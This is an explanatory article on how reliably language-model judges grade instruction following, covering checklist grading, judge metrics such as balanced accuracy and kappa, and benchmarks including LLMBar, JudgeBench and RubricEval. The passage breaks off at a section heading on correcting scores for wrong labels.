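# How reliable are language-model judges on hard instruction-following cases?

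## How does a language model grade instruction following?

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, and instruction following is its ability to meet the demands in that prompt. Most real prompts contain several demands. A user may want a summary that stays under 100 words and avoids jargon, and a response can do one and not the other. Developers measure instruction following to compare models and to train them by rewarding responses that comply. Both uses require checking many responses, and human checkers are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a second language model, called the LLM judge, which reads each response and returns a verdict on it.

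A *requirement* (also called a "constraint", "criterion" or "rubric" in papers) is one checkable demand taken from an instruction. A *checklist* is the full list of requirements for one instruction, and a *violation* is a requirement that the response fails to meet.

### Requirements that code can check

A test can do without human checkers by including only requirements that a short program can verify. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built such a test set, IFEval, at Google and described it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, including a minimum word count, a list of forbidden words and a ban on commas. Each requirement is written in English in the prompt and stored as a setting for the checking program. In an example from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and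 colleagues, 2025), the prompt calls for a blog post of at least 400 words, and the setting holds the relation "at least" and the number 400. The program counts the words and returns true if there are at least 400 and false otherwise.

A check like this takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it can grade a response wrongly if its settings don't match the prompt. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model whose training used IFEval's checker, shows the checker's input for a prompt about managing stress. The prompt asks for at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The word-count setting includes the relation "less than", but the bullet setting is just the number 3, and Zhou and colleagues describe that check as an exact count. A response with four bullet points would then fail the check even though it meets the user's request for at least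 three.

Formatting can also make a program reject a response that follows the instruction. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the added asterisks prevent an exact string match. IFEval therefore includes a second, "loose" score. The program tests eight versions of the response, some without the asterisks and some without the first or last line, and passes the response if any version complies. This can let through a response that breaks the instruction, such as one that meets a word limit only after the program removes its first line.

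Models have since come close to a perfect score on the test. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, met every requirement in 76.9% of the prompts under the strict score. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%.

The larger limit is that programs can't check many ordinary requirements. Zhou and colleagues concede that the standard behind "write with a funny tone" is unclear. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test set for judges, includes a requirement that the model answer in the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. Code can count the words in the answer but can't determine whether they sound shy. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had already met this problem with open-ended chat questions, which have no single right answer to compare a response with, so both word-overlap measures and hand-written rules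 fail. They used strong models such as GPT-4 in place of human graders and called the method "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that is still used.

### From an instruction to a checklist

Asking a model (or a person) whether a response "followed the instruction" doesn't settle how to grade a response that followed most of it. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) addresses this by splitting each of its 500 instructions into yes/no questions, 2,250 in total, and having GPT-4 answer them. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten customers, five positive and five negative, each opening with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It is split into eight questions, including whether each review is just one sentence long. The answer to that question must be no if even one review runs to two sentences.

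The evidence that splitting instructions into yes/no questions helps came from three human experts. Qin and colleagues had them grade responses to 50 of the instructions twice, first with a score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions, and compared how well they agreed on which of two models had done better. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.28 with the scores to 0.53 with the questions. This is a large gain, though some of it may come from familiarity, because the experts had always read each response once before they answered the questions.

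InFoBench scores a model by the share of all the requirements in the test set that it met, so long checklists count for more. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), another test set for judges, instead scores each response by the share of its own checklist that it met. Averaging these scores can give a different result. If a model meets both requirements of a short instruction and four of the eight in a long one, InFoBench's method gives 60% and averaging gives 75%.

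People, language models or both can write the checklist. In InFoBench, a subject expert wrote each one and a second expert approved it. Wen and colleagues had language models draft checklists where none existed, and people corrected them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *XIFBench*, had GPT-4o draft them, with directions to take every item strictly from the instruction, make it indivisible and phrase it as a yes/no question. How the checklist is written limits what any judge can do. A response can't fail a demand that the checklist omits, and a vague demand can remain vague in the checklist. For example, one of InFoBench's easier items is whether a questionnaire is "helpful" for hotel guests.

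### One grading, step by step

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example. The instruction is to write two sentences without the letter "e", with correct grammar and valid words. The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree."

The judge receives a prompt that describes it as a strict evaluator and contains the instruction, the response and a numbered checklist of three requirements. For each requirement, it must return "yes", "no" or "partial", using "partial" only when there is clear evidence that the response partly complies. It must consider each requirement independently, assume nothing that is missing, and give no credit for fluency when a requirement fails. It must output only structured data so that a program can read the verdicts.

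The first requirement is that the text has exactly two sentences, and the correct verdict is yes. The second is that the text avoids the letter "e", and the correct verdict is no, because "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain it. The third covers grammar and word usage, and the correct verdict is yes. The response scores two thirds under the rule of Wen and colleagues, but zero under the all-or-nothing rule in *AM-Thinking-v1*, which gives a reward of 1 only if a response meets every requirement.

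A judge that overlooked the three words would score the response as perfect under either rule. Qin and colleagues describe a similar error, in which GPT-4 passed a 17-character string that should have had exactly 20. A line of code would find every "e", and IFEval has a check for letter frequency, so only the grammar requirement needs a judge. Giving the judge the whole checklist is simpler than separating out the requirements that code can check, but it leads to errors on requirements that a program would get right.

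A *reference label* is the verdict that counts as correct in a test of judges, such as "no" for the second requirement. The reference labels in MCJudgeBench are *human labels*, meaning that people assigned them. Other test sets take reference labels from code or from other language models. *Meta-evaluation* is testing a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels.

### Three forms of grading

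The MCJudgeBench prompt is an example of *whole-checklist grading*: one call to the judge returns a verdict on every requirement.

In *one-by-one grading*, the judge checks each requirement in a separate call. Pan and colleagues define this as a function that takes an instruction, a response and a single requirement, joined into one prompt, and returns 1 if the response meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. They found this form more accurate than whole-checklist grading, but it requires more calls. The checklists they drew on hold 20,685 requirements for 4,273 instructions, so grading one response to each instruction takes 20,685 calls instead of 4,273, and every call repeats the instruction and the response.

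InFoBench asks GPT-4 the questions one at a time within a single dialogue, where GPT-4 can still see its earlier answers. Qin and colleagues also tried asking all the questions at once and asking each independently, but preferred the dialogue. Their prompt leaves out the instruction itself because they assumed the questions already cover it.

The third form, *comparing whole responses*, uses no checklist. Zheng and colleagues show the judge a question and two answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, test this skill with 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other strays from it but may be misleadingly appealing. A comparison yields a preference, which some training methods need, but it doesn't identify the requirement that failed. It also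 scales badly with the number of responses. Eight responses to an instruction with five requirements make 28 pairs to compare, against 8 calls for whole-checklist grading and 40 for one-by-one grading. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant that needs fewer calls, in which the judge gives a single response an overall score. They warn that such scores may miss small differences between responses and may shift when the judge model changes.

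### Scoring the judge

Checklist verdicts are easy to compare with reference labels, but the comparison can produce very different numbers. For example, a hypothetical judge might grade 100 requirements, of which the responses met 80 and violated 20.

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Requirement violated | 12 | 8 | 20 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which here is 76 plus 8 out of 100, or 84%. It is high even though the judge missed 12 of the 20 violations, because four fifths of the requirements were met, so a judge that tends to say "met" is usually right. A judge that said "met" every time would score 80%.

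*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on violations, so the two count equally. The judge was right on 95% of the met requirements (76 of 80) and 40% of the violations (8 of 20), which gives a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. Guessing or passing everything would give 50%.

*Macro-F1* is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for violations and one for met requirements. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. For violations, recall is the share that the judge caught (8 of 20), and precision is the share of its "violated" verdicts that were right (8 of 12), so F1 is 0.50. F1 for met requirements is about 0.90, which makes macro-F1 about 0.70.

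*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The reference labels are "met" 80% of the time and the judge's verdicts 88% of the time. If the two were independent, both would be "met" in 70.4% of cases and "violated" in 2.4%, for a total agreement of 72.8%. The judge's actual agreement of 84% is 11.2 points higher, out of a possible 27.2, so kappa is about 0.41. On the scale that Qin and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

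The next table compares this judge with two others, one that passes everything and a stricter one that is right on 80% of each kind of case.

| Judge | Met requirements passed | Violations caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Lenient | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 67.5% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
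| Stricter | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The stricter judge is no more accurate than a judge that always says yes, even though it catches twice as many violations as the lenient one. Real test sets have a similar imbalance, with most requirements met. In IF-RewardBench, the responses met 74.6% of the requirements. In MCJudgeBench, 555 of the 653 labels are "yes", so a judge that always said yes would be 85% accurate, within a percentage point of the best judge that Lee and colleagues tested.

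*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, argues that balanced accuracy should be the standard metric for choosing a judge. Its main objection to the alternatives is that they change with the mix of cases even when the judge's error rates don't. If the lenient judge graded 100 met requirements and 100 violations with the same error rates as before, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 67.5%, its macro-F1 from 0.70 to 0.65 and its kappa from 0.41 to 0.35, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 67.5%.

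Even macro-F1 can be higher for a judge that misses more violations. In one real case reported by Collot and colleagues, with 83 violations among 1,000 responses, one judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the compliant responses. A second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and macro-F1, while the first scored higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, which includes judges far worse than anyone would deploy, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real judges.

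Balanced accuracy is unstable when violations are scarce. The easy part of MCJudgeBench contains only six clear violations, so a single verdict changes the share caught by 17 percentage points. Kappa measures consistency between two raters, which makes sense for tone or persona because the reference label is often one reader's opinion against another's. Collot and colleagues' objection that consistency is irrelevant once the truth is known has less force in these cases.

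### Scoring a ranking

Training often depends more on how a judge ranks several responses to the same instruction than on any single verdict. *Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose an instruction has four requirements. Response A meets all of them, B misses one, and C misses that one and another, so the correct order is A, B, C. If the judge's scores give the order A, C, B, two of the three pairs are in the right order (A above B and A above C) and one is in the wrong order (C above B). Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. It ranges from −1 for a fully reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

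Wen and colleagues count a pair only if one response meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. Without that rule, they would have to decide whether missing a word limit is worse than missing a tone. They use tau-b, a version of the measure that adjusts for ties, which are common in checklist scores. If the judge overlooks one of C's two violations, B and C both score 0.75, and tau-b is about 0.82. If it overlooks every violation, all three responses score 1.0, and tau-b is undefined because the judge has not ranked anything.

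## What did the first tests of these judges find?

Early tests of LLM judges compared their choices with the preferences of human graders, which were often a matter of taste. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions from Zheng and colleagues, human graders agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement on AlpacaFarm, another collection of human preferences, was 66%. One AlpacaFarm instruction asks for a yes-or-no question. The two responses are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the reference label favors the first. A judge that picks the second is marked wrong, even though it has made no real error.

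In October 2023, Zeng and colleagues released LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs, with the paper *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. To keep taste out of the comparison, they designed each pair so that only one response follows the instruction.

### Pairs built to mislead a judge

The Natural set has 100 pairs, drawn from AlpacaFarm and from a compilation of 15 older datasets. The researchers read every pair and discarded or rewrote those without a clear winner, so the pairs are easier to decide than a random sample would be. For example, an instruction to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" could mean negating or reordering it. They changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced one response with "Covered with snow were the trees."

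The other 319 pairs form the Adversarial set, where the response that breaks the instruction often looks better. For 134 of them, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar one in the same dataset. A weak model answered the original instruction. The wrong response was an existing answer to the similar one, written by a stronger model or a person. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right response is just "96", and the wrong one is a fluent explanation of the general formula. (The weak model had actually answered 144, and the researchers corrected it by hand.)

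For 92 more pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. One instruction asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong response explains "bigger fish to fry" instead. For another 47, GPT-4 wrote a response meant to look right without being helpful, but most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong. At least one of the 47 pairs kept is debatable. A user asks for a nickname, and the reference label favors a response that first asks for an interesting fact about the user over one that offers the nickname "Nickname". The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs themselves.

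The researchers also tested each candidate pair on four ChatGPT-based judges, in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

Two human experts independently judged each of 80 sampled pairs and agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 Adversarial ones, or 94% overall. The experts had not built the pairs, but they had co-written the paper and knew what the test was for, so ordinary graders might agree less.

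The models did much worse on the Adversarial set. The table shows each judge's accuracy, averaged over both orders of the responses, with a plain prompt and with the combination of prompting strategies that worked best for GPT-4.

| Judge | Natural, plain | Natural, combined | Adversarial, plain | Adversarial, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 96.0% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 82.0% | 86.5% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
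| Falcon 180B | 76.0% | 62.5% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA 2 70B (Meta) | 77.0% | 76.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 82.5% | 32.0% | 38.9% |

A score of 32% is too low to come from guessing. ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 picked the wrong response about twice as often as the right one, which suggests that they consistently preferred polished responses to ones that followed the instructions. ChatGPT's score is low partly because the researchers kept pairs it had judged wrongly, but they didn't select pairs this way for LLaMA 2, which did almost as badly.

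Most of GPT-4's ten-point gain came from a few rules that Zeng and colleagues added to the prompt. The main ones were that the judge should put exact compliance ahead of detail and helpfulness, and that a response shouldn't contain more or less than the instruction asks for. These rules alone raised the Adversarial score from 73.1% to 80.8%. The combined prompt adds two steps before the verdict: the judge writes a small checklist of up to three questions specific to the instruction, and it writes its own answer for reference. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4's first question was whether the response provides exactly three tips. With the rules in place, asking GPT-4 to explain itself before choosing lowered the score to 76.6%, and the explanations often favored the better-looking response even more.

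### Choosing a model or choosing a prompt

LLMBar's first results covered only five models, too few to tell whether a prompt that helped GPT-4 would help judges in general. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined each of 25 open models with each of 15 grading protocols, making 375 judges. A protocol is the prompt or series of prompts that the judge works through. The paper tested these judges on four sets of human-labeled pairs: the two parts of LLMBar, 200 pairs from MT-Bench, and 411 pairs of summaries written to a specific request.

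The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the choice of protocol. Averaged over all protocols, accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to 84.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest. Averaged over all models, accuracy ranged only from 60.8% to 67.9% across protocols, and the best protocol was 1.7 points above the plain prompt. Some of the most elaborate protocols, including debates between copies of a model playing different roles, did worse than the plain prompt. Ranking the models by their accuracy with the plain prompt gave almost the same order as ranking them by their average over all 15 protocols (a Spearman correlation of 0.983, where 1 means the same order).

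This comparison somewhat understates how much prompts matter. The models range from useless to the best open ones of their time, and nobody choosing a judge would seriously consider the bottom half. Averaging over models also hides that a protocol can suit one model and not another. With the best protocol for each test set, weaker models tended to gain more. Llama 3.1 405B gained 3.2 points on average, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral gained 9.4. But Liu and colleagues identified those protocols after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose in advance should expect smaller gains.

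The small gains in ReIFE are consistent with GPT-4's ten-point gain on LLMBar. ReIFE's plain prompt already includes rules against bias taken from the LLMBar work, and those rules had produced nearly eight of the ten points. A badly suited prompt can still lower a judge's score considerably. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, the plain prompt scored 84.5% on the Adversarial set, while the prompt from AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard, scored 70.2%. On MT-Bench, AlpacaEval's prompt did better, scoring 83.7% to the plain prompt's 79.8%. A prompt can therefore make a judge better at predicting which response people like but worse at finding the one that did what the user asked.

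### JUDGE-BENCH and JudgeBench

Two other test sets from this period have nearly the same name and seem to support opposite conclusions. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH from 20 datasets with human annotations, covering tasks from translation to toxicity, and tested 11 models on it. In their revised version of June 2025, they conclude that agreement with people varies widely but that models can be reliable judges of instruction following. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report in *JudgeBench* that GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 50.9%, which they describe as no better than random guessing.

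The optimistic conclusion rests on LLMBar, the only instruction-following dataset in JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o's Cohen's kappa was 0.84 on the Natural set, far above its average of 0.28 across all the datasets with categorical labels, but it fell to 0.58 on the Adversarial set. Gemini 1.5's kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.29. If the right response comes first in about half the pairs, a kappa of 0.58 means an accuracy of about 79%. Bavaresco and colleagues confirmed the LLMBar pattern with newer models, but they didn't test those models on new instructions.

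JudgeBench mostly tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers is correct, rather than how well it assesses instruction following. It has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. *J4R* (2025), a paper on training judges, also notes this limited coverage. The reference labels come from answer keys and automatic checks. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems when asked directly and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly with a more detailed prompt, so judging was about as hard for it as solving. A judge that can't solve a physics problem will struggle to tell which solution is right, but it doesn't need to know physics to check that a response has three bullet points.

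The way they selected pairs made the test harder still. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o was therefore judging its own answers to questions on which it was unreliable, and the two answers were similar in style.

The effect of selection is clearest when the judge, prompt and scoring stay the same. Under those conditions, GPT-4o scored 91.0% on LLMBar's Natural set, 70.7% on its Adversarial set and 56.6% on JudgeBench. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.0%, 72.2% and 64.3%. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude's own answers, Claude's score fell almost 20 points, to 44.8%. The four other models they tested lost between one and seven points, so most of Claude's drop came from the pairs being selected against it.

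JudgeBench presents each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, so guessing at random each time would be right on only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o's 50.9% is better than that, though a judge with arbitrary but stable preferences would also get about 50%. The stricter count probably explains much of the gap between GPT-4o's 70.7% on the Adversarial set and the 78.8% measured by Liu and colleagues, who used a prompt from the same source but averaged the two orders. Even by the strict count, o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, reached 80.9% on JudgeBench at its highest reasoning setting.

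### What a pair cannot show

LLMBar soon became less useful for comparing strong judges. In the ReIFE results, GPT-4o reached 97.5% on the Natural set, and o1-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, reached 88.6% on the Adversarial set. By March 2026, Wen and colleagues had run five judges on LLMBar and described it as approaching saturation, the point at which strong judges score too close to the top for the test to separate them.

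A judge can score this well on LLMBar without being able to check a response against a list of requirements. The instructions in the Adversarial set average only 27 words, which leaves little room for multiple requirements. Many of the wrong responses answer a different question, which is easier to notice than one missed requirement out of six.

A longer instruction wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the judge gives only one verdict per pair of responses. Suppose one response meets all five requirements of an instruction and the other violates two. A judge that notices only one violation still picks the right response and gets full credit. A judge that notices neither but prefers the tone of the better response also gets full credit.

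Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show how lenient a judge is. Exactly one response in each LLMBar pair is acceptable, and the judge has to choose one, so it never sees two responses that both fail. A judge that would pass almost anything when grading a single response can still pick the better of two. A developer who wants to know what share of requirements a model met needs to know how often the judge passes violations. LLMBar also has only one pair per instruction, so it can't show whether a judge would rank several responses correctly.

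Zeng and colleagues found early evidence of the gap in 2023. In a side experiment, they added a mechanical wording requirement to each instruction and told the model to prioritize it over quality. They chose the requirement so that a weak model's response met it and the other, usually more polished, response did not. GPT-4 with the added rules scored 46.6% on these pairs, compared with 80.8% on the Adversarial set. The combined prompt, which includes GPT-4's own answer to the instruction, raised this only to 55.6%. On pairs about addition in base 9, the same change raised GPT-4's score from 21.3% to 93.5%, presumably because its own worked answer gave it something to compare the responses against. Such an answer helps much less when the judge has to check the exact wording of another response.

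## How do GPT-4o, Claude and newer judges do on the hard cases of RubricEval?

RubricEval, which Pan and colleagues released in March 2026, tests one-by-one grading, so unlike LLMBar it can measure how often a judge passes responses that violate a requirement. It has 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a response and one requirement, divided into EASY and HARD parts. Its best-known result is GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 55.97% on the HARD part, only about six points better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, scored 55.65%.

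Language models selected the HARD items and wrote their reference labels. Both facts affect how to interpret these scores, Claude's much more than GPT-4o's.

### From 20,685 requirements to 1,452 hard ones

The instructions and checklists come from six existing test sets: InFoBench, ComplexBench, CFBench, AdvancedIF, StructFlowBench and SysBench. Pan and colleagues used only requirements that people had written or checked, and sorted the instructions into four types. Constrained instructions make several demands in a single message. Compositional instructions connect their demands logically, for example with a condition that determines which task the model should do. Multi-turn instructions build up over a conversation. System instructions include a system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

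| Instruction type | Source test sets | EASY items | HARD items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | InFoBench, ComplexBench, CFBench, AdvancedIF | 368 | 316 |
| Compositional | ComplexBench | 130 | 110 |
| Multi-turn | StructFlowBench, AdvancedIF | 663 | 431 |
| System | SysBench, AdvancedIF | 873 | 595 |
| Total | | 2,034 | 1,452 |

The researchers drew on several sources to reduce the influence of any one of them, but AdvancedIF still supplies 64% of the items.

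For each instruction, RubricEval picked one of nine open models at random to write the response. These models have 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and most belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. RubricEval's violations are more realistic than LLMBar's, which were mostly constructed mismatches, because RubricEval keeps the mistakes the models made on their own. But those mistakes are typical of small and mid-sized models. A developer grading one of the strongest current models will see fewer violations, and probably subtler ones.

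The labels come from a three-stage process. It begins with four models, called the base judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One requirement in the set, that a travel video script keep a friendly and engaging tone throughout, can illustrate the stages.

1. Each base judge grades the whole checklist in one call. If all four give the same verdict on the script's tone, the researchers drop that requirement. Only disputed requirements go on.
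2. The base judges grade each disputed requirement again, this time with attention to that requirement alone, and explain their verdicts. If all four now agree that the tone is friendly, "met" becomes the reference label and the item joins EASY.
3. If the base judges are still split, two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four explanations and each give a verdict. If they agree, their verdict becomes the label and the item joins HARD. If they disagree, the researchers drop the item.

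EASY items are easy only relative to HARD ones, since every EASY item caused a dispute in the first stage. EASY and HARD together make up 17% of the original 20,685 requirements, and HARD alone makes up 7%. If GPT-4o is wrong on 44% of the HARD items, they add about three percentage points to its error rate on the full collection. So a judge can score close to chance on HARD and still have good accuracy on an ordinary checklist.

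HARD also lacks the most contentious cases, because the test excludes items on which o3 and R1 disagreed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out some genuinely hard cases.

### The scores

In the main test, each judge wrote an explanation before its verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy for the 12 judges tested on HARD, four of which were also tested on EASY.

| Judge | EASY | HARD | Role in building the test |
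|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.81% | Wrote HARD labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.04% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.93% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55% | 75.89% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.55% | Wrote HARD labels |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.28% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.17% | 70.24% | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.87% | 63.85% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.08% | Base judge |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 59.17% | Base judge (as V3.2-exp) |
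| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.65% | Base judge |

Good results on EASY don't guarantee good results on HARD. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, were almost level on EASY, but Qwen3-235B fell by 26 points on HARD and gpt-oss-120b by 14. GPT-4o fell the most, by 28 points. Models built for long reasoning did better than ordinary models from the same company: o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 14 points, and R1 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by the same margin. This comparison may be biased toward reasoning models, because the HARD labels came from two such models and others may tend to reach similar verdicts.

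The overall score is an unweighted mean across the four instruction types, so the 110 Compositional items count as much as the 595 System items. This helps GPT-4o, which scored 67.99% on Compositional items and 57.85% on Multi-turn items, but only 48.51% on Constrained items and 49.54% on System items, both slightly worse than guessing. Weighting each type by its number of items would move Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-4o, at about 55.8% to 53.2%.

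The Compositional scores also depend on very few items. On this type, o3 had a balanced accuracy of 80.97% but a macro-F1 of only 67.09%. A gap that large is possible only if one label, "met" or "violated", applies to at most 22 of the 110 items. Changing one verdict on the rarer label would then shift a judge's Compositional score by at least 2.3 points and its overall score by nearly 0.6. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are only 0.32 points apart overall, so one such change could reverse their order. The gap between them and Gemini 3 Pro is much too large to come from a few items.

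The published table may contain a copying error. On System items in HARD, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B have the same balanced accuracy (62.48%) and the same macro-F1 (57.28%). Two judges could match on one of these by chance, but they are unlikely to match on both to two decimal places. If one judge's pair of figures is wrong, its overall score is also wrong, by a quarter of the error.

### The judges that selected the items

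No HARD item received the same verdict from all four base judges in the second stage, so one, two or three of them were right on each item. Their mean accuracy on HARD in that stage must therefore lie between 25% and 75%. The same limits apply to their mean balanced accuracy, because they hold for each item separately, and they would hold even if every label were correct.

Selecting items on which judges disagree can make an excellent judge look mediocre. Suppose four judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All four are right on 65.6% of items and all four are wrong on 0.01%, so they split on the other 34.4%. Each judge is right on 24.4% of all items while at least one other is wrong, so its accuracy on the split items is 24.4 / 34.4, or 71%. If each judge were right 99% of the time, that figure would rise only to about 75%.

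Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.65% therefore doesn't measure how well it grades difficult requirements in general. One base judge could still have done very well. If Claude had been right on every second-stage item, the other three would have averaged at most 67%. Its low score does suggest that, by the standard of o3 and R1, it was wrong on these disputed items more often than GPT-4.1, which faced the same limits and scored seven points higher. Strictly, the limits apply only to the second-stage verdicts, and the published scores come from a later run, but the same models would mostly repeat their verdicts.

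The three base judges in the table average 59.3%, well below the 71% in the example. If the labels are right, two or three of the four judges must have been wrong in many of these disputes, rather than just one.

Selection has the opposite effect on EASY. The label on an EASY item is the verdict that all four base judges gave, so any of them would score 100% if it gave the same verdicts again. In a separate experiment on a sample of the items, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on EASY and 63.2% on HARD. Much of that drop comes from how the researchers divided the items, so only part of it can be evidence that HARD items are harder.

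GPT-4o did not help select the hard cases, but a test can also disadvantage models related to those that did. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined test sets made by removing questions that a chosen model could answer. The remaining questions could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model. With the strongest filters, scores on two sets of sentence pairs were also close together, between 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the models' ranking. Five of the 12 judges on HARD have similarly close scores, between 55% and 64%.

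GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, a base judge, so the two may make similar mistakes. But a judge can share a developer with a base judge and still score well above 56%. GPT-5.1, also from OpenAI, scored 72.28%, and the two Gemini 3 models scored about 80% and 83% even though an older Gemini was a base judge. GPT-4o was also the weakest of the four judges tested on EASY, so its low HARD score probably reflects a real weakness. Claude's HARD score is mostly uninterpretable.

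### Labels that models wrote

One of the judges at the top of the table, o3, also helped set the HARD labels. Each label is a verdict that o3 and R1 both gave, so o3's score partly measures how consistently it repeats itself. When it gave those earlier verdicts, o3 could also read the explanations of the four base judges. Without them, it departed from its earlier verdicts on about 15% of the items (averaged over met requirements and violations), and R1 did so on about 26%. The explanations may have corrected real mistakes or persuaded both models to give the same wrong verdict, and the scores alone can't show which.

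Helping to label the items doesn't guarantee a judge a high rank. R1 helped, but four judges beat it, and three of those had no part in the labelling. Gemini 3 Pro is the best evidence that a judge can do well on HARD, because it neither selected the items nor labelled them. It was less than two points behind o3 on balanced accuracy and slightly ahead on macro-F1, 79.51% to 79.10%.

Such an advantage is often impossible to separate from real ability. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer, which could make those families look safer than they are. Two of the families scored higher than the comparison group, but both already had a reputation for strong safety training. Likewise, a high score for o3 could reflect either real skill as a judge or an advantage from how the test was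 built.

Pan and colleagues checked the model-written labels against human judgments on 160 randomly sampled items. Two annotators labelled each item independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. Their final verdicts matched the model's labels 85.0% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.702. The researchers conclude that the labels can serve as trustworthy ground truth. With only 160 items, sampling error alone means the true agreement rate could be anywhere from roughly 79% to 90%.

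The 85.0% figure combines EASY and HARD items, and the HARD labels are probably less accurate than that. In an earlier set of disputed items that the researchers had labelled by hand, the base judges' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. If EASY labels are equally accurate and the 160 sampled items have the same mix as the full test, about 93 of them are EASY and three of those have wrong labels. The other 21 mismatches would then fall among about 67 HARD items, so 31% of the HARD labels would be wrong.

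This is one scenario, and it could be too pessimistic. The annotators can also be wrong, and Pan and colleagues mention cases where they considered the models' labels more objective than the human ones. But the labels on HARD can be 85% accurate only if those on EASY are no more accurate, which would be surprising because HARD consists of the items that the base judges couldn't settle.

### Correcting the scores for wrong labels

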